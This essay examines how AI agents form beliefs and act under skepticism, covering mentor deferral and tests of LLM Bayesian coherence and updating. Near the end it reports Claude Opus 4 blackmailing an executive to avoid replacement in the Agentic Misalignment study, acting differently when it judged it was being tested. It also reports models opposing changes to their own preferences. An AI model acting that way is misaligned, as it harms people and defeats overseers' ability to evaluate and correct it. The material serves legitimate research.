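Another option is to leave the agent's credences unchanged and add an instruction for cases its principles don't settle. For instance, if the leak agent has no verdict after one minute, it could close the valve when the alarm is ringing and leave it open otherwise. This prevents endless deliberation and gives the agent an act to perform when the principles don't rank any act above another.

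The designer can use ordinary credences to choose the default, so it need not be arbitrary. Suppose the agent hears a single alarm on 1,000 occasions and its decision rule permits both acts every time. About 279 of the alarms are genuine. The total loss is 10,000 if the agent always closes the valve, 27,900 if it always leaves it open, and about 18,950 on average if it picks at random. The default lets the designer's evidence influence what the agent does even when the agent's own evidence doesn't, without adding to the agent's beliefs.

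A default doesn't help an agent that ranks inaction first, because it has a verdict and never reaches the default. A default can also take effect in a situation the designer didn't foresee. If the same pipe feeds the fire sprinklers, water from the sprinklers may set off the leak alarm, and closing the valve would then be the worst thing to do. The same is true if the designer ignored the rig operator and the operator exists, since the default would trigger the penalty. Anyone who can keep the agent deliberating can also choose when the default applies.

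### Asking a mentor

The agent could instead ask someone. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that combines worst-case reasoning with a mentor, who may be a human being or a program that engineers already trust. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates its credences over a list of possible models of the world, using Bayes' theorem.
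2. It takes the most probable models until their total credence exceeds some level β, such as 0.95, and sets the rest aside.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward on any of those models is highest. That lowest reward is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
4. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its credences, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world.
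5. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, it lets the mentor choose the act. It also does this whenever its best pessimistic value is 0.

The last clause covers the agent that feared that simulators would punish it whatever it did. If every act leads to a reward of 0 on some model that the agent takes seriously, the agent calls the mentor instead of freezing.

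The procedure can also rescue an agent with a dogmatic prior. In the earlier example, closing the valve was really worth 0.8 more than doing nothing, but the agent was too confident of hell to try it. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would close the valve. In step 4 it picks the ordinary world about 4.8% of the time, and there the mentor does better by 0.8. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it falls below 0.8 on 40% of those occasions, so the agent asks for help at about one step in 52. Once the mentor has closed the valve and no hell has followed, the agent can rule that hypothesis out. The rescue doesn't depend on a good prior, though it may come too late to prevent water damage.

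Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help approaches 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between acts with rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better act more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody told it which events to avoid. The proof uses a hypothesis very like the hell environment. For any unprecedented event, there is a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. The agent can't rule this model out, because it fits all the evidence so far. If β is high enough, the model stays among those in step 2, and causing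 the event has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent is cautious here because of the same feature that makes skeptical hypotheses so hard to rule out.

This caution requires extreme pessimism. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the starting credence in the true model and c × w is the starting credence in its disastrous twin. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping that bound to 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor take all the actions at first.

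The design has other limits:

- The guarantees hold only if the true world is on the agent's list of models and the mentor's policy is on its list of mentors.
- The performance results concern the long run, and don't say how long it takes.
- No computer could run the agent except with a very simple list of models.
- An unprecedented act is sometimes the right one. If nobody has ever closed the valve, a very pessimistic agent will leave the first closing to the mentor, who may be asleep.

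Deferral also assumes that the agent has identified the mentor correctly. On a rig, whoever controls the signals can also send answers in the mentor's place. If the impostor is consistent, the theorems still apply, but they guarantee that the agent will do at least as well as it would by following the impostor's advice.

### Specifying the epistemology indirectly

Each of these options requires the designer to get something right in advance. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that designers could instead point the AI to a standard, such as the principles that govern human thinking, as we would correct them after ideal reflection. The AI would then work out what the standard requires, so designers would not have to spell out a prior and the rules for using it. This could protect against designers' mistakes, such as leaving out a hypothesis or choosing a prior that turns out to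 be dogmatic.

But the AI needs some way of forming beliefs before it can learn how humans form theirs. If it starts out almost certain that it is on a rig, it will doubt that there are any humans to study. So the designer still has to supply an initial epistemology, though perhaps a cruder one would be enough.

It is also unclear what the AI should copy from people. If Hume is right, people don't get past skepticism by following a principle, so an AI that extracted only the principles we endorse on reflection might leave out whatever keeps us acting. It might do better to copy how people actually revise their beliefs, but then it would copy their prejudices too. If we are in a simulation, an AI that was as confident as we are that we aren't would share our error. Unlike an agent with an atheist prior, it could still correct the error if we would do so on reflection.

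### Would an agent keep a commitment it can't justify?

A superintelligent AI may well lack the human quirks that Corabi has in mind, but it could still have a substitute for them. Designers could give it a fixed default or a protected update routine, neither of which requires anything like a human mind. Even if they add neither, training that rewards results should tend to weed out systems that freeze, much as evolution presumably weeded out animals that did.

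Less obviously, a capable agent may keep such a commitment even after it notices that nothing justifies it. Suppose the leak agent has a built-in credence of 0.01 that its alarm's two error rates have swapped. It can't justify this number, so it considers moving to 0.5, which seems more neutral. At 0.5 the alarm would carry no information about leaks, and the agent would leave the valve open at the next ring. But the agent has to evaluate the change using its present credences, and on those, closing the valve at that point is better by about 14.6, so it will keep the 0.01.

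This gives some reassurance to a designer who chose well. But an agent with a dogmatic prior would defend that prior in the same way, so the defense is not evidence that a commitment is good. Evidence about where a commitment came from, however, can give the agent an ordinary reason to revise or keep it. Learning that 0.01 was a typing error would be a reason to revise it, and learning that engineers have tested thousands of alarms and never seen a swap would be a reason to keep it.

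An agent would discard a commitment merely because it lacked a justification only if it had a rule requiring this. A designer might add such a rule, since "hold no belief that you cannot justify" sounds sensible. But Sextus's arguments would then lead the agent to give up everything, including the rule, which it can't justify either. A person who accepts the rule in a seminar still acts on ordinary beliefs afterward, because the instincts that Hume described take over, but a machine might actually follow the rule. Corabi's paralysis therefore seems most likely in an agent that was built to demand justification without limit, or that picked up this demand from philosophers.

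## Testing whether an actual AI system updates and acts as the principles require

Whether existing AI systems follow the accepted principles is an empirical question, as is whether any of them demands justification without limit. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers don't write Bayes' theorem into them, so researchers have to infer how they update from their behavior.

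### What a language model has instead of an updating rule

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. For each word, the training penalizes the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This pushes the model toward Bayesian behavior. Suppose each text comes from one of many kinds of source, and call the kind z. The best possible prediction is then

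P(next word | text so far) = the sum, over every z, of P(next word | z) × P(z | text so far)

A model that predicts text well behaves as if it were inferring what kind of source it is reading and updating that inference as it reads. *Everything Is Prediction* sets out this interpretation but warns that real models only partly behave like Bayesian predictors. For instance, their predictions can change with the order of the examples in a prompt. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* also treats a model's ability to learn from a prompt as a by-product of training. A Bayesian predictor adapts fastest on average to tasks like those it trained on, but this guarantees little about any one unfamiliar task.

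It is also unclear what counts as a language model's credence. The leak agent stores the number 0.279 where its designer can read it. For a language model, researchers can use the probability it states when asked, the probability it gives to the words that state the proposition, or an estimate decoded from its internal activity, and these can differ. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares stated and decoded beliefs in strategic games. The decoded beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the stated ones in the early rounds, but departed further from it as the games went on.

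### A Dutch book that a reader can repeat

Coherence is the easiest norm to test, because nobody has to know the right answer. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about its next return, putting each question in a separate session. Let z be that return divided by the standard deviation of the previous 60. In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave these probabilities:

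- 0.4000 that z is at least −1 and below 0
- 0.3833 that z is at least 0 and below 1
- 0.8167 that z is at least −1 and below 1

The third should be the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. A bookmaker can therefore buy the first two bets from the model and sell it the third. If each bet pays 100, the bookmaker spends 78.33 and takes in 81.67:

| Where z falls | Bookmaker collects | Bookmaker pays out | Profit, with the 3.34 from the prices |
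|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 100 | 100 | 3.34 |
| From 0 to 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.34 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 0 | 3.34 |

Anyone with access to a chatbot can run this test by asking for the probability, to four decimal places, that tomorrow's highest temperature in some city will round to between 10 and 14 degrees, then between 15 and 19, then between 10 and 19. Each question needs a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers could just add them up. If the first two probabilities don't add up to the third, there is a Dutch book against the model. Rounding the probabilities can account for a profit of at most 0.015 on three bets of 100.

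The size of the profit means little by itself, because the bookmaker could double it by doubling the bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar instead divide the profit by the total stake, which in the example gives 3.34/300, or about 0.011. By this measure, the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.002 and Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199, about a hundred times as much. The models' accuracy varied far less, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

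Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt included a count of how many past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when told to do the count itself and then adjust.

### Easy and hard tests of coherence

People do badly on tests like these, so comparing them with a model is useful. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reused a study in which Americans had judged who would win various states in the 2020 presidential election. They ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 participants, telling it to answer as a person of the same age, sex, education and home state.

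The probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state should add up to 1. The human participants' totals were off by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004. GPT-5 was less consistent on conjunctions. In 18.8% of cases it gave "A and B" a higher probability than it gave A or B alone, compared with 58.5% for the human participants. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, which may have helped it to be consistent, and because it had probably learned the election result in training, although the instructions told it to answer as if it didn't know.

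A harder test uses the *law of total probability*. For the leak agent, the law says that the credence in a leak before a reading must equal the average of its possible credences afterward, weighted by how likely each is:

0.068 × 0.279 + 0.932 × 0.001 = 0.02

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on questions of this kind. For example, a model might see a news source's track record and one of its reports. It then had to give four probabilities, each in a separate session: that the report was true, that the source was careful, that the report was true if the source was careful, and that the report was true if the source was careless.

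Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the weighted average in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate inconsistency that persists from answers that merely vary with the phrasing:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
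| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to large errors and comes from a different set of answers. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly vary with the wording, so averaging several of them would help. Averaging would help less with Gemini because its gaps vary with the wording about as much as GLM's but don't average out to zero.

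All seven models were nearly consistent on synthetic questions that stated every number. They had more trouble when they needed to estimate the numbers themselves, especially in questions that combined several claims. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while Grok used 7,200. Within each model, answers with a larger gap tended to have a larger error, so a designer could use the gap as a warning sign even without knowing the right answer. The averages come from only 90 questions, though, and the models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, so the exact order in the table isn't reliable.

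### Do the updates match Bayes' theorem?

A model can be coherent at each moment and still update badly. The most direct test is to ask it for a prior, the likelihoods and a posterior, and then check whether the posterior follows from the other numbers. *BASIL* (2025) uses this method to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If a model gave the leak agent's prior and likelihoods but a posterior of 0.9, it would be inconsistent with its own numbers, whether or not the pipe was leaking.

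*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that models assign to words instead of asking the models for numbers. In one example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers", and the question is how much this raises the odds that the speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, the change in the log-odds should equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The paper compares the two in 6,460 cases for each model.

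The correlation ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 about a hundred times as large, and larger models generally did better. But all the models updated too little. Even for that version of Qwen, the log-odds moved on average only about 0.48 times as far as they should have. This is close to the learning rate of 0.5 that kept the leak agent from closing the valve after an alarm.

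Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-update. They suspect the cause involves their evidence sentences, to which the models assigned much lower probabilities than to the authors' names. They tested only models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and only before the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, so the result may not apply to current chatbots.

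### Teaching a model to update

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's choices to test how it updates its beliefs. The model acts as a travel agent for a simulated customer with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer wanted. There are only 624 possible customers, so a small program can apply Bayes' theorem exactly and show the best achievable performance.

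Qiu and colleagues then trained some of the models further. One version learned from examples in which the travel agent always chose correctly. Another learned from the recommendations of the Bayesian program, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The percentages of correct recommendations on new sets of flights were:

| Travel agent | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37 | 37 |
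| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no extra training | 45 | 51 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's choices | 57 | 76 |
| The Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |

Guessing would give 33%, so the untrained Gemma had learned almost nothing from five rounds of feedback. Training on the program's guesses, even though some were wrong, worked better than training on the correct choices, because the guesses depend only on what the customer has revealed so far, while the correct choice in an early round often depends on preferences that nobody could have known yet. What Gemma learned from this training also carried over to booking hotels and to a shopping task with real products.

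A model might copy the program's choices without having anything like its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, decoded approximate credences about the customer from the middle layers of the trained versions of Gemma. The decoding was more accurate in the version that had learned from the Bayesian program. When they altered the network's internal activity to insert a different prior about the customer, the recommendations changed partly in line with that prior.

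This suggests that the training gave the model beliefs that it uses, at least to some extent. The model's mistakes also fit this interpretation. When it disagreed with the program, it usually leaned toward the program's second choice, giving that option an average probability of 52%, against 17% for the third. But the models were small, and Tsvilodub and colleagues looked only at the flight task, so a designer can't conclude that a model would treat evidence about its own surroundings the same way.

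### Predictable changes of mind

The sum that gave the leak agent a credence of 0.02 can also be used to test how a model updates. An agent that follows Bayes' theorem can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it should already have changed that credence. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether models that reason at length are responding to reasons or just becoming more confident in their first opinion.

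Six models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debate forum, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly the reasoning supported a claim at each step, from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in this rating, given the rating before the change. An ideal Bayesian would score 0. With a score of 0.1, the change in one step for a rating that starts at 0.9 will on average be 0.06 higher than for a rating that starts at 0.3.

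The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. Oddly, the three exceptions all came from prompts that told the model to stick to its first opinion. The score averaged 0.037 on the forecasting questions and 0.103 on the contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped overall. On the forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate predictions.

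A weakness of the method is that GPT-4o rated what the models wrote. A model that opens with cautious phrases and ends with a firm conclusion will get a positive score even if the odds at which it would bet haven't changed. He and colleagues chose to measure expressed beliefs because those are what users see. Random errors in the first rating wouldn't explain the result, since they would push the score below 0. The six models are now old, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

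### Consistency of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of choices, in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two states they preferred, "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model that answers "A" both times has no preference between the two states. They then looked for the utilities that best predicted the answers.

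Larger models were more consistent. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with apples, pears and quinces. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The larger the model, the closer the utility of a lottery came to the expected utility of its prizes.

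These results support standard decision theory less than they may seem to. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference, so the test is weak evidence about completeness. Finding a preferential gap would require Thornley's test, which uses small improvements to an option. The lottery result is an average, so some models may still have Allais's preferences. The models' stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what they do. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, even the largest named the option with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time.

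Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. They add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes, but the finding supports the earlier argument that an agent will judge a change to itself by its present values.

### Giving an agent explicit credences

A designer can store credences outside a language model rather than rely on the model to have sensible ones. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) propose such a design in *The Silent Scholar Problem*. For each proposition, the agent keeps two numbers, α for evidence in favor and β for evidence against. When new evidence arrives, the agent multiplies both by a forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, and then adds 1 to the appropriate number. Its credence in the proposition is α/(α + β).

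If γ were exactly 1 and both numbers started at 1, this would be Carnap's rule with λ = 2. Forgetting makes the agent quicker to notice that something has changed. Take the alarm that rang in 1,000 tests before a technician cut its wire. After five silent tests, Carnap's rule still gave a credence of 0.994 that it would ring in the next one. With γ = 0.95, the two numbers never add up to much more than 20, so the five silent tests carry more weight:

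- α = 20 × 0.95⁵, or about 15.5
- β = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴, or about 4.5
- credence = 15.5/20, or about 0.77

An agent that forgets past observations also forgets the 1 that β started with, which was its only protection against overconfidence. After 100 rings in a row, its credence that the alarm will ring again is 0.9997, compared with 0.990 under Carnap's rule.

Chong and colleagues want the agent to use these numbers to decide what to ask about. It looks for the propositions it is least sure of, posts its views on public forums and treats the replies as evidence. In their simulations, an agent that did this learned faster than one that asked at random, but it fell behind for a while after the truth suddenly changed.

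They tested the counting rule on simulated propositions, so their results don't show how well a language model would work with it. The model would have to decide whether a reply counts for or against a proposition, and any bias in that judgment would bias the resulting credences. The design also treats propositions as independent. If the agent gathered evidence about "it will rain" and "it won't rain" on different occasions, it could end up with a credence of 0.6 in each, and a bookmaker could sell it bets on both that together guarantee a loss.

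### When a model doubts that its surroundings are real

Imran and colleagues note that a model that updates well can infer more from subtle cues, including cues that someone is testing it. It can also draw the wrong conclusion.

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted an account of a conversation with Gemini 3, a Google model he had tried just before its release. The model would not accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images, it accused him of trying to trick it and pointed out supposed signs that they were AI-generated. Karpathy then realized that he had not turned on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model ran a search and accepted the date.

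The model's suspicion resembles the hypothesis, in White's argument, that something is faking the meter's report. Suppose the model began with a credence of 0.1 that the year was 2025, 0.3 that it was 2024 and the user would forge evidence, and 0.6 that it was 2024 and the user was honest. An article from 2025 rules out the last possibility, which raises the credence in 2025 to 0.25 and the credence in a forger to 0.75. Further articles change neither credence if a forger could have produced them just as easily. But if the model then ran a search that the user couldn't tamper with, and that had only a 1% chance of showing 2025 when the year was really 2024, a result of 2025 would raise the credence in 2025 to about 0.97.

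The doubt was stubborn but not radical, since one good piece of evidence removed it. The main mistake was probably in the prior. Developers release models some time after their training text ends, so a model's prior should favor a date later than the events in that text. Gemini also kept answering despite its doubt, though what it said was wrong.

Some evidence also suggests that a model acts differently when it believes it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. In one version, they told it to first consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. These conclusions were the model's own statements,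 and whatever led it to suspect a test may also have made it behave better, so the belief may not explain the whole difference. Still, Casper's proposal would predict a difference in this direction for an agent that expects someone to be watching.

The same belief could make an agent more dangerous if it thinks that only finishing the task matters in a test. Suppose the agent values finishing at 5 whether or not it is in a test, and one way of finishing does harm that it values at −40 if its surroundings are real. An agent certain that they are real will refuse, because 5 − 40 = −35. An agent with a credence of 0.9 that it is in a test will go ahead, because 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 1. The second agent applies expected utility correctly, and the harm comes from its mistaken credence. This is a more immediate worry for a designer than Corabi's paralysis.

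This tells us little about a future superintelligence. Gemini doubted a date and some documents, but it took the rest of its beliefs for granted and argued from them. Neither model faced the skeptic's question of how it could trust any evidence at all. Both had learned from text by people, who mostly carry on despite skepticism, and their developers had then trained them to be useful. A superintelligence might have a different design, or might follow a skeptical argument much further. We should also expect to see few paralyzed systems even if paralysis is common, because a developer whose model froze during training would probably fix or abandon it before anyone else could use it.
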